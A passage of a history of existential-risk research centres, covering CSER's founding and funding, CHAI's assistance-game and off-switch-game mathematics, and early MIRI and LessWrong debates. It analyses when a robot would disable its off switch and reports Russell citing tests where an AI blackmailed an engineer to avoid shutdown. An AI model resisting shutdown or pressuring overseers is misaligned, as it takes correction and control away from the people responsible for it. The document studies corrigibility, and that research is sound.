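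A subject normally becomes respectable because people have done good work on it. Price proposed to use the respectability that physicists and biologists had already earned so that the work could begin, and academics seldom propose this openly. He reasoned that if scholars avoided a danger because it sounded like science fiction, nobody would find out whether it was real, and he counted their avoidance as a danger in itself. But this reasoning would justify studying any far-fetched catastrophe, and a university can't study them all. Price needed some evidence that this one deserved attention, and in 2012 he relied a good deal on the fact that people like Tallinn took it seriously.

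The founders chose the advisory board as part of the same plan. The first list included Bostrom and Chalmers, the Harvard geneticist George Church and David Spiegelhalter, Cambridge's professor of the public understanding of risk. By the time of the centre's first public lecture, 26 scientists had joined, including Stephen Hawking, the economist Partha Dasgupta and the zoologist Robert May. Price told Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, that the founders had chosen extremely well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness".

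Hawking's role as an adviser showed that he thought the subject worth studying, but it was weaker evidence than a referee's report because it didn't show that he had checked an argument. When the university announced the centre, there was no CSER research for him to check. Price still believed that the plan worked. In 2015 he said that AI risk had become much more of a mainstream topic in two years, partly thanks to CSER. He may have been right, but *Superintelligence* and Elon Musk's warnings date from the same two years, so it is hard to say how much of the change CSER caused.

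### The "Terminator centre"

The announcement of 25 November 2012 got a great deal of attention, but not of a kind that would make the subject respectable. The Uehiro Centre's *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic* collected some of the headlines, including "'Terminator centre' to open at Cambridge University" and "Killer robots? Cambridge brains to assess AI risk". The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* opened with a picture of the Terminator, though its list of dangers began with biotechnology. The BBC reported that the scientists said it would be "dangerous" to dismiss concerns about a robot uprising. Price had called it dangerous to dismiss the concerns, but he was describing machines that were "not malicious" and had interests that didn't include people, rather than an uprising.

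In the LessWrong thread *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a reader reviewed 16 news stories about the centre. Eight had a picture from the Terminator films, and 11 mentioned the films in the text. Only New Scientist had neither a Terminator picture nor a reference to HAL or Arnold Schwarzenegger. The Guardian put the Terminator in the header of an article by Rees that contained no science fiction.

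The sample was small and not random. The journalists were not entirely to blame, because the university's own article opened with I. J. Good, mentioned that he had advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, and gave far more space to AI than to any other risk. It also quoted Price's stronger version of Tallinn's remark in the taxi. In this version, Tallinn on his gloomier days considered an AI accident a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer, not just an equally likely one. One headline turned this into "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer".

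Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI and later ran CSER, wrote in the thread that the founders had planned the publicity as a "media splash". He disliked some of the coverage but was pleased that the term "existential risk" was reaching people. He added that the centre had no employees and that its founders were still looking for seed money.

### Finding the money

Tallinn supplied the first funding, close to $200,000. In 2013 Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities agreed to host CSER and help administer it, and Tallinn's gift paid FHI for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time so that he could manage CSER. The founders had meanwhile applied to the European Research Council, together with Bostrom and Dasgupta, for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The application passed two rounds, and they expected to hire a full team in the spring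 of 2014 if it succeeded.

In April 2015 the team had still not arrived. Hebden described a network of people with no physical centre and enough money for three postdoctoral researchers, who would start that summer. Ó hÉigeartaigh told her that people wrongly assumed a university would "just" give money to a centre with famous names attached. Cambridge had quickly lent the founders its reputation, but they had to raise the money for salaries elsewhere.

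The Templeton World Charity Foundation, set up with the fortune of the investor John Templeton, paid for much of what came next. Its grant for a project called "Managing Extreme Technological Risks" supported five postdoctoral researchers and part of the time of senior Cambridge academics. Other funders paid for specialists in synthetic biology, environmental tipping points and AI policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Sergay that the Templeton money had been "absolutely central", because traditional funding bodies did not easily support such interdisciplinary work. The foundation published these interviews in a series about the impact of its own grants, so the praise is not surprising. The complaint about traditional funders is more credible, since Sandberg had the same experience at Oxford.

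In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in all disciplines, gave Cambridge a much larger sum, £10 million, for a ten-year centre on AI. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) lists Price and the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as its leaders, with branches run by Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in 2016, and Price was its academic director until October 2021.

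Price calls the new centre a spin-off from CSER with a wider purpose. He told Sergay that engineers designing a self-driving car know they want it to go safely from A to B. People also want AI in general to be safe, he said, but nobody knows where B is. The centre was therefore to study the benefits of AI and what people should aim for with it, as well as the dangers. The University of Cambridge (2015) announced that the centre would look at short-term and long-term questions.

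The Leverhulme grant is the best evidence that funders outside the founders' circle trusted them with a large project. But like Bostrom's European grant the same year, it funded a broader subject than the one that had brought the applicants together. The new centre would have had plenty to do even if AI posed no threat to humanity. CSER, whose remit included that possible threat, continued to depend on one grant after another. In 2018 it had about 20 researchers.

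### AI beside pandemics, climate change and nuclear war

According to Hebden, the centre took on a broad range of topics early because of Rees. This suited Price too. A Cambridge zoologist had told him that designer bacteria were the real worry and that AI seemed far-fetched by comparison, and a centre for AI alone would have had little to offer someone with that view. Price also thought it was a mistake to draw a sharp line between existential risks and merely catastrophic ones, since they raise such similar research questions. He still thought the extreme cases mattered most, and cited Derek Parfit's argument that a disease that killed everyone would be much worse than one that killed 98% of people, because it would also prevent all the generations that the survivors might have had.

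Tallinn had a different reason for CSER's breadth. He told Popular Science that the other risks were "really just gateway drugs", meaning that people who came to CSER worried about climate change might start to worry about superintelligence too. At dinner during the same visit to Cambridge, he told a fellow guest that he had no interest in near-term risks. The remark gives critics grounds to see CSER's other research as a way to draw people towards AI risk. But Tallinn didn't speak for Rees, or for the biologists and lawyers at CSER, most of whom had no reason to treat their own subjects that way.

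The centre's broad scope led to some good debates. Its first monthly seminar, in March 2015, was about experiments that made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, multiplied the small chance of a laboratory accident by the number of people a pandemic could kill, and estimated that a year of such research in one laboratory would cause at least 2,000 deaths on average. He told Hebden that the research would be too dangerous even if his estimate were 1,000 times too high, which would mean two deaths a year. Derek Smith of Cambridge, a co-author of the original study, replied that scientists needed to know which mutations mattered to prepare for a natural pandemic.

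Lipsitch and Smith disagreed about real experiments, and other scientists could check the accident records and mortality figures behind the estimate. Nobody could have held the same debate about superintelligence, because there were no relevant accident records for AI. Studying the two risks in the same building let people compare methods, but it didn't give them better evidence about whether an AI would seek resources or resist shutdown.

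The other drawback was that AI got a smaller share of the work. By early 2020 it was one of four research areas, alongside biological risks, the global environment and a general programme on extreme technological risks. CSER (2020) listed six peer-reviewed papers from the previous few months. Only one was about AI, and it discussed whether researchers should publish work that others might misuse. Another modelled the rise and decline of the Western Roman Empire with differential equations and concluded that Marcus Aurelius should have shrunk the army and stopped debasing the coinage. A third argued that if everyone alive agreed to let humanity die out, they would still wrong their ancestors, who had made sacrifices for posterity.

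These papers covered varied subjects and went through ordinary peer review, which is some evidence that the centre had become a normal, if eclectic, academic department. Its staff also criticised their own field. One paper on the list reviewed methods for quantifying existential risks and found that the field often repeated figures from badly applied methods when better ones existed. Luke Kemp, a CSER researcher, later co-wrote "Democratising Risk", a broader attack on the field's methods.

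CSER had fewer AI researchers than FHI, but they too brought the subject to AI conferences. In February 2020 Ó hÉigeartaigh and the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo helped organise a safety workshop at the main American AI conference, in New York. They also had a grant to study different kinds of AGI and the risks of each.

### Two directors and a degree

In November 2023 Cambridge placed CSER in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, together with the Leverhulme Centre and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The Institute describes the other two centres as working on AI, and CSER as studying risks that could lead to human extinction or civilisational collapse. That description of CSER's work is looser than Bostrom's definition of existential risk, since it includes a collapse from which people recover.

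By then the centre had a new director, Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University who had started that July. He was an interesting choice for a centre that warns of catastrophes because he had written a critical history of the campaign against the "population explosion", a danger experts once took very seriously. CSER (2023) said he was working on a book about how large institutions have predicted and prepared for the end of the world.

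In July 2024, three months after Oxford closed FHI, CSER (2024) advertised for two assistant professors to run a master's degree, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience. It called the course the world's first full-time postgraduate degree in existential risk studies, and had four years of funding for the posts. Connelly left before the course started, having accepted a job that autumn at Columbia as vice dean for AI initiatives. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) advertised his post for one year, during which the centre would make a case for a permanent position, "conditional on the success" of the new degree.

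Twelve years after the founders had drawn on Cambridge's reputation, the university had still not committed to paying for a permanent director, though it would consider doing so if the centre could attract students. That condition is hard for a research group to meet but fairly common, because teaching departments have a claim on a university's regular income that grant-funded centres do not. Part of the new director's job was to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University".

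The first students on the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience arrived in October 2025. FHI had never offered a degree of its own, so in this respect Cambridge went further than Oxford. The course covers global risks in general rather than superintelligence in particular, and its title does not mention existential risk. *Seeking supervisors for the new MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience*, a notice from Cambridge's data-science centre, C2D3, lists AI technologies as one of six fields for optional modules, along with health protection, biosecurity, governance and policy, disaster risk and nuclear security. The compulsory modules cover risk and resilience around the world, with sessions on subjects such as gender, inequality and the environment. A student could probably earn the degree without spending much time on the danger from AI that Tallinn raised in the taxi.

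Sonja Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, became director in March 2025. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*, she studies nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. She has written with Shahar Avin of CSER about machine learning in nuclear weapons systems, where the fear is that AI could help to start a war between countries even if no machine has goals of its own. She was still director in May 2026, when the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* (2026) announced an open course on nuclear weapons that Cambridge had helped to launch, and reported her warning that a new arms race may have begun.

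## Berkeley: the Center for Human-Compatible AI

Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley in August 2016. It studies only AI, and most of its founding members were computer scientists, whereas Cambridge's centre studied many kinds of catastrophe and employed few AI researchers. According to Russell's *Progress Report* (2023), CHAI is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab, so its members work alongside people who build robots and learning systems.

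Russell was a leading figure in AI long before he founded the centre. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* reports that more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries use *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. Unlike Bostrom and Price, who had to persuade AI researchers from outside the field, Russell had co-written the book from which many of those researchers learned the subject. Critics could hardly say that he did not understand how AI works, though his expertise does not show that he is right about superintelligence, which nobody has built.

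### The launch grant and a forecast

Open Philanthropy funded the center's launch with $5,555,550 over five years. Russell's collaborators at Berkeley were the roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern joined from Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja from the University of Michigan. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) quotes Russell as saying he was thrilled to "launch a serious attack" on what Bostrom had called the essential task of our age.

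The foundation hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish AI safety as part of mainstream machine learning. It also wanted to help researchers learn about the subject and build careers in it. It knew of no mainstream academic as senior as Russell who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI. Price had relied on the reputations of Cambridge's physicists and biologists, but Russell and his colleagues were already well regarded by the people they wanted to convince.

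Russell's other funding included about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, and $280,000 from DARPA, the American military's research agency. He had also applied for a very competitive National Science Foundation grant of $7 million to $10 million, but Open Philanthropy did not wait for the result. He thought CHAI could spend up to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year.

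When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that two years later CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the foundation's technical advisers would consider CHAI's reputation reasonably good. The part about reputation probably came true. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation to donors, later said that CHAI's senior members had a very strong reputation in the field. But Founders Pledge relied on research by Open Philanthropy's staff, so this was not an independent check.

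The spending is harder to judge. The launch grant supplied about $1.1 million a year, so CHAI needed roughly $900,000 a year from elsewhere to reach the target. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in January 2021. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists the new grant as $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year. CHAI had therefore probably passed the target by then, but the grants do not show whether it did so by August 2018.

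### How a robot could learn what someone wants

Like Bostrom, Russell worries about machines that pursue a fixed objective that leaves out much of what people want. Interviewed by Piper (2019) for *AI could be a disaster for humanity*, he compared this to the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Russell doubted that designers could list everything the machine must not do, pointing out that people have been writing tax law for 6,000 years and companies still find loopholes.

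Stuart Russell proposed three principles for designing AI, which he explained to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine's only objective should be to help people get what they prefer, it should be uncertain what those preferences are, and it should learn about them from what people do.

The technical work started with inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had proposed in 1998. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by having the system watch someone behave and work out what reward they are trying to get. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two flaws in using this method to give robots good goals. One was that a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee for itself. Designers can avoid this by giving the robot the fixed goal of satisfying the person, whatever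 the person turns out to want.

The second flaw is that the method assumes people act as efficiently as they can, as though no robot were watching. Someone who quickly makes a cup of coffee teaches the robot less than someone who slows down, explains the steps and shows it where to find more coffee.

Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues therefore turned the problem into a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone programming these as separate goals.

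They illustrate this with an example about paperclips and staples. Suppose a woman values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. She can make two items while the robot watches, and then the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If she considers only her own output, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot can tell that she prefers staples but not by how much, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot learns that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever she values a paperclip at between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

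The researchers also ran a simulation in which a robot learned which parts of a grid were valuable by watching a simulated human move around. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from efficient ones. But the simulated human was an algorithm, and the researchers acknowledged that designers cannot program real people to follow their half of the best joint strategy.

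The game was also very hard for a computer to solve. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed and removed the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. In their larger examples, the human's best strategy still included teaching.

### The off-switch game

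The same approach suggested an answer to Omohundro's worry that almost any goal would give a machine a reason to resist being switched off. As Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined when a robot would leave its off switch enabled.

The robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. It doesn't know U, but it has probabilities for the possible values. It has three options. It can act at once, for instance after disabling the switch, it can switch itself off, or it can propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Being off is worth 0. If the human is rational and knows U, the options are worth:

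- Act at once: E[U], the average value of U.
- Switch itself off: 0.
- Defer to the human: E[max(U, 0)], because the human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative.

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must then be true on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The robot therefore never loses by deferring. If U could be either positive or negative, deferring raises its expected payoff, because the human will prevent the bad outcomes and allow the good ones.

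For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. A robot designed to get the best result for the human will therefore keep its off switch, even though it calculates that its plan is probably good.

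People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when e reaches 0.4. Above that, the robot does better by disabling the switch. The threshold equals the probability that the robot's plan is bad because, with equal stakes on both sides, the robot should defer only while the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot 99% sure of its plan would stop deferring to anyone who erred more than 1% of the time.

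The paper gives a more general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of deferring = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, so E[π′] measures how strongly that decision responds to the action's real value. Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is most attractive when the robot is unsure and the human chooses well, and least attractive when the robot is confident and the human's decisions are close to random.

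A robot is sometimes right to disable its off switch. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers can't just make it extremely uncertain, because it would be of little use if it had too little idea which actions were worth proposing.

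Orseau and Armstrong dealt with interruptions by stopping them from affecting what a system learned. In 2015, MIRI and FHI researchers tried to make a robot indifferent to its off switch. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) treats uncertainty about the reward as a separate approach. A robot that is uncertain about the reward can take a person reaching for the switch as evidence that its plan is bad, so it has a reason to leave the switch working.

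### Objections and replies

The calculation assumes that the robot's probabilities are sound. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey, whose work MIRI supported, asked what happens if the programmers make a mistake. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign. If so, the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54 and takes it no matter what the human says.

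In 5% of cases the human loses 50 from this, an average loss of 2.5, which outweighs anything they could gain in the other 95%. An ordinary off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. If the programmers hard-wire the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and stop the robot if it disobeys, for an average result of 0.9. But this fails if the robot can get around the switch.

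The proof assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. Carey found no error in it, but argued that people need an off switch most when something else has already gone wrong. He also argued that designers can't protect against every mistake by making the machine uncertain about everything, since no real computer could do the calculations. This is a decisive objection to treating the off-switch game as a safety guarantee, but not to building machines that are uncertain about their goals, because designers can also give them a hard-wired switch, as Carey's own example suggests.

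CHAI's researchers largely accepted the criticism. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already listed errors in the robot's model as a subject for future work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch of CHAI and David Krueger, cites Carey to support the point that a badly specified form of uncertainty can leave a system resistant to correction.

Another limitation is that the robot in the game can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, study those sources and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists the absence of other sources among the conditions on which the result depends. This condition matters particularly for advanced AI, which could learn a great deal about people from books and recordings. As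 the robot becomes more certain, it has less to gain from deferring. This is harmless if its conclusions are right, but an overconfident robot would have just as little reason to defer.

A later CHAI paper dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an AI assistant that helps someone delete files. The assistant knows whether it has code for an old or a new operating system, and only the human knows which system the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

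| Computer's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. But if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant does better by sometimes avoiding the off switch, even though it shares the human's goals and the human is perfectly rational.

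If the assistant told the human which code it has, the human could make the right decision in every case, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues show that full communication of this kind always makes deferring safe for the assistant. But the assistant may defer less with limited communication than with none, and it may also defer less if it knows less or the human knows more. In practice, an assistant that avoids the switch for the user's benefit can look just like one with bad goals.

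The game also assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking. In the earlier example, if taking up the human's time lowers the payoff by more than 4, the robot should act without asking, because deferring gains it only 6 − 2 = 4. Garber and colleagues credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing that the original result depends on this assumption. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Tobias Wängberg and colleagues criticised the bell curve and the model of human error as usually unrealistic. They worked out what the robot should do for any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes.

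*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more philosophical objection. The off-switch game assumes that people have a utility function, a single scale on which they could in principle rank every outcome. Isaiah Berlin held that some values, such as liberty and equality, cannot be measured on a common scale. If he was right, a robot that is uncertain which utility function someone has may be looking for something that does not exist.

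This would be a serious problem for a machine meant to make all of a society's decisions, but a less serious one for a machine choosing whether to delete files. Researchers have also begun to relax the assumption. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recasts the game for people who sometimes neither prefer one of two options nor consider them equally good.

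Other researchers try to make machines accept correction without relying on uncertainty. In Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), the machine puts obeying people and preserving their access to its off switch ahead of its ordinary task. Nayebi also shows that a machine can always accept correction and still do more harm than good, so a working switch doesn't solve the whole alignment problem.

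### What other researchers took up

CHAI reached the audience that the early papers on AI risk had missed. The paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning appeared in 2016 at NIPS, now called NeurIPS. *The Off-Switch Game* appeared in 2017 at IJCAI, a long-established general AI conference, and the paper by Malik and colleagues appeared in 2018 at ICML. Many of the examples in these papers concern coffee, cars and office supplies. As with Orseau and Armstrong's paper, referees could check the mathematics without deciding whether superintelligence was likely.

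The two 2016 papers acknowledge support from public funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, as well as from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. As with Bostrom's European grant, this support does not show that the agencies shared the researchers' fears.

Other researchers extended these ideas. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) applies them to partners who must do different tasks, so copying the other player would not help. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) returns to the problem of people who do not try to teach. Suppose a person is equally likely to have either of two goals, and one action is the single best choice for the first goal but ties with one other action as the best choice for the second. A robot that sees a perfectly rational person take that action can be only two-thirds sure that the person has the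 first goal.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) credits Alan Fern and colleagues with independently introducing much the same kind of game, which researchers now call an assistance game. The paper describes AssistanceZero, also from 2025, as the first scalable method of solving such games. AssistanceZero helped a player build in Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This was a large advance on the earlier example of choosing between paperclips and staples, although misunderstanding a player's goal in Minecraft does little harm.

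AI companies mostly adopted a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers ask people to compare a system's answers, train a model to predict which ones people prefer, and train the system to score well with that model. The system learns from human choices, as Russell wanted, but the method doesn't require the trained system to track its uncertainty about what people want. Garber and colleagues cite an argument that assistance games are better because a machine that learns and acts at the same time has a reason to ask questions. Few companies have used assistance games to build their main products.

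Founders Pledge exaggerated when it wrote of a proof that CHAI's method produces "provably beneficial AI systems that are necessarily deferential to humans". The original proof assumed a rational human and a robot with sound beliefs, and Garber and colleagues found that even under these assumptions the robot might not defer if it knew something the human did not. Founders Pledge's other claim, that CHAI could give a controversial subject "academic legitimacy", is better supported, since CHAI's papers passed review at the conferences where machine-learning researchers normally publish.

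### Students, money and the centre in 2026

CHAI's students earn ordinary doctorates, so universities and companies can hire them without taking a view on existential risk. Founders Pledge reports that the centre was training 25 to 30 doctoral students in 2020–21 and took about seven interns a year. Former members had found positions at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and DeepMind. Hadfield-Menell, who led both 2016 papers as a graduate student, became a professor at MIT. CHAI's annual workshop grew from 85 participants in 2019 to 150 in 2020, when it moved online.

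The centre still depended heavily on one funder. Open Philanthropy had given it more than $17.1 million by June 2022, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. The next two donors listed had given nearly $780,000 and just over $120,000. Open Philanthropy also paid for help through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate non-profit, including $705,000 over two years, partly to employ machine-learning researchers, and $1,126,160 for a computing cluster. A grant for interns, originally $500,000, had risen to $1,050,000 by May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*.

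The five-year renewal of January 2021 was due to end around the start of 2026. In September 2026 the only annual report on CHAI's website covered the year to May 2023, so outsiders had little recent information about its budget. CHAI was still open, and Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* named Russell as the centre's director in 2026.

By then Russell was warning about machines built differently from those in his papers. He told an audience in India that around 2020 the field had "started just imitating human beings", and that systems trained on human writing were picking up human aims such as staying alive. He cited tests in which a system blackmailed the engineer who was due to switch it off, using compromising emails it had found about him. The tests show that some systems will resist shutdown in situations researchers have set up. They are weaker evidence for Russell's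 explanation, because a system might also resist for the reason Omohundro gave.

In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell said that developers should have to meet strict safety requirements before releasing a system, as aircraft makers do. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster, he still recommended machines that are never completely certain of their objective. But he also called for a cryptographic shutdown code that a dangerous system could not crack, disable or delete when copying itself. This code would be a stronger version of the hard-wired switch in Carey's example and would not depend on the machine having a reason to defer.

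## What the university centres owed to MIRI and LessWrong

MIRI, which supported Carey's criticism of the off-switch game, had ties to the university centres before the one at Berkeley existed. People at MIRI and the centres read the same blog, wrote papers together and shared several donors. This history can be interpreted as universities improving and testing rough ideas from the internet, or as universities lending prestige to ideas that had not earned it.

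### A blog that began at Oxford

FHI helped to start Overcoming Bias, a group blog about rationality and the future, in November 2006. Hanson, an FHI research associate, and Yudkowsky wrote much of it. Yudkowsky's posts included most of the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to think clearly. LessWrong, a forum that many people associate with outsiders to academia, opened in 2009 as a joint project of FHI and the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. Overcoming Bias later became Hanson's personal blog. When critics complained that the Singularity Institute had no connection with mainstream institutions, its supporters mentioned Oxford.

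Ideas went in both directions. Bostrom used Overcoming Bias to propose how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. One imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. According to Sandberg's notes, Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed the proposal in a 2021 FHI report.

In 2007 Yudkowsky described "Pascal's mugging" on the same blog. In this puzzle, a stranger makes a promise or threat so large that even a tiny chance of its being true seems to outweigh the money in one's wallet. Bostrom published a three-page paper on the puzzle in the philosophy journal *Analysis* in 2009, a small but clear example of a blog post becoming a journal article. The puzzle soon came up in arguments about whether to give money to Yudkowsky's institute.

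### Whether journals were worth the trouble

Some people at the Singularity Institute doubted that they should write for journals at all. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the institute, had explained on LessWrong how it could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals. He then posted the case against doing so in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He wrote that articles on websites seemed to have had more readers and more effect than the journal versions. Journal papers took a lot of time, money and expertise, and had to get past biased reviewers and editors who disliked novelty. He added that it was easier to "collaborate with (and greatly influence) established mainstream academics".

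The first two reasons are sensible for a small charity that wants readers. The complaint about reviewers is weaker, because an author can't easily tell a biased reviewer from one who has found a mistake. The last reason suggests that the institute could gain academic influence while leaving most of the academic work to others.

The institute nevertheless rewarded academic writing. A commenter who knew its visiting fellows programme recalled an internal system that awarded points for conference papers and for karma, the score LessWrong users get when others vote for their posts. Another commenter, under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, told Muehlhauser that his papers seemed "fluffy" because they argued for obvious points, such as that human-level AI was likely before 2100. This commenter considered the papers more outreach than research but still saw a strong case for publishing,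 since journalists who want an expert call people with publications.

That commenter described academic standing as a way to get attention. A paper can also expose an idea to people who might refute it, but this benefit hardly came up in the exchange.

### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

Holden Karnofsky helped to run GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends some to donors. His early view was that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong choice for a donor (GiveWell 2010).

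In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn tried to change the other speaker's mind by quoting Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer. Looks had told AI developers that "you really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says". This was a real endorsement from an engineer, but he made it at FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford, a meeting for people who already took the subject seriously.

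In 2012 Karnofsky posted a critique of the institute on LessWrong with three main objections. The first was that a supposedly friendly superintelligence would be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. If he was right, superintelligence was more dangerous than the institute claimed, and the institute's solution was nearly useless.

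Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best route and then drive. Karnofsky thought programmers could build even very advanced AI as a tool, which would have no reason to deceive anyone, and then use it to study how to make agents safe.

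Yudkowsky replied that a badly designed tool would go wrong in much the same way as a badly designed agent. A systems administrator in the same discussion said that when one of his programs answers a question reliably, he lets it act on the answer so that he doesn't have to.

Bostrom later warned in *Superintelligence* that a tool with a powerful enough search for solutions might produce a harmful plan that nobody intended. Drexler's later work at FHI on specialised AI services was closer to Karnofsky's position. As the administrator had forecast, AI companies first sold systems that mainly answered questions and then gave them the power to run code and use the web. Karnofsky was right that very capable AI could start as a tool, but this offers limited protection if its owners have good commercial reasons to turn it into an agent.

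The third objection was that the institute's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions, particularly a sudden jump to AGI. Less general AI might first change the world so much that any theory of friendliness worked out in 2012 would be useless. Karnofsky compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

He also doubted that the institute was competent to do the work. Its supporters pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no public statement by either man supporting its specific views. Having heard both speak, he suspected that they disagreed with those views. He enjoyed the Sequences but thought they didn't prove that their author was rational, just as good essays on basketball wouldn't prove that the writer could play. He wanted to see successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations.

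The institute had some academic allies by then. Chalmers, for instance, had recommended one of its documents to his readers. But Karnofsky was asking for agreement with the institute's conclusions, which a recommendation does not imply.

Muehlhauser read a draft and accepted much of the criticism. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct or had not been clearly answered in the institute's writings. He added in the comments that when he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice. This supports Karnofsky's complaint that the institute made too little effort to get useful outside criticism.

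Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he had met relied mainly on a different argument. They held that MIRI's goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity. Karnofsky considered this a form of Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky also rejected the argument, as Karnofsky had acknowledged in 2012, so it would be unfair to attribute it to MIRI itself.

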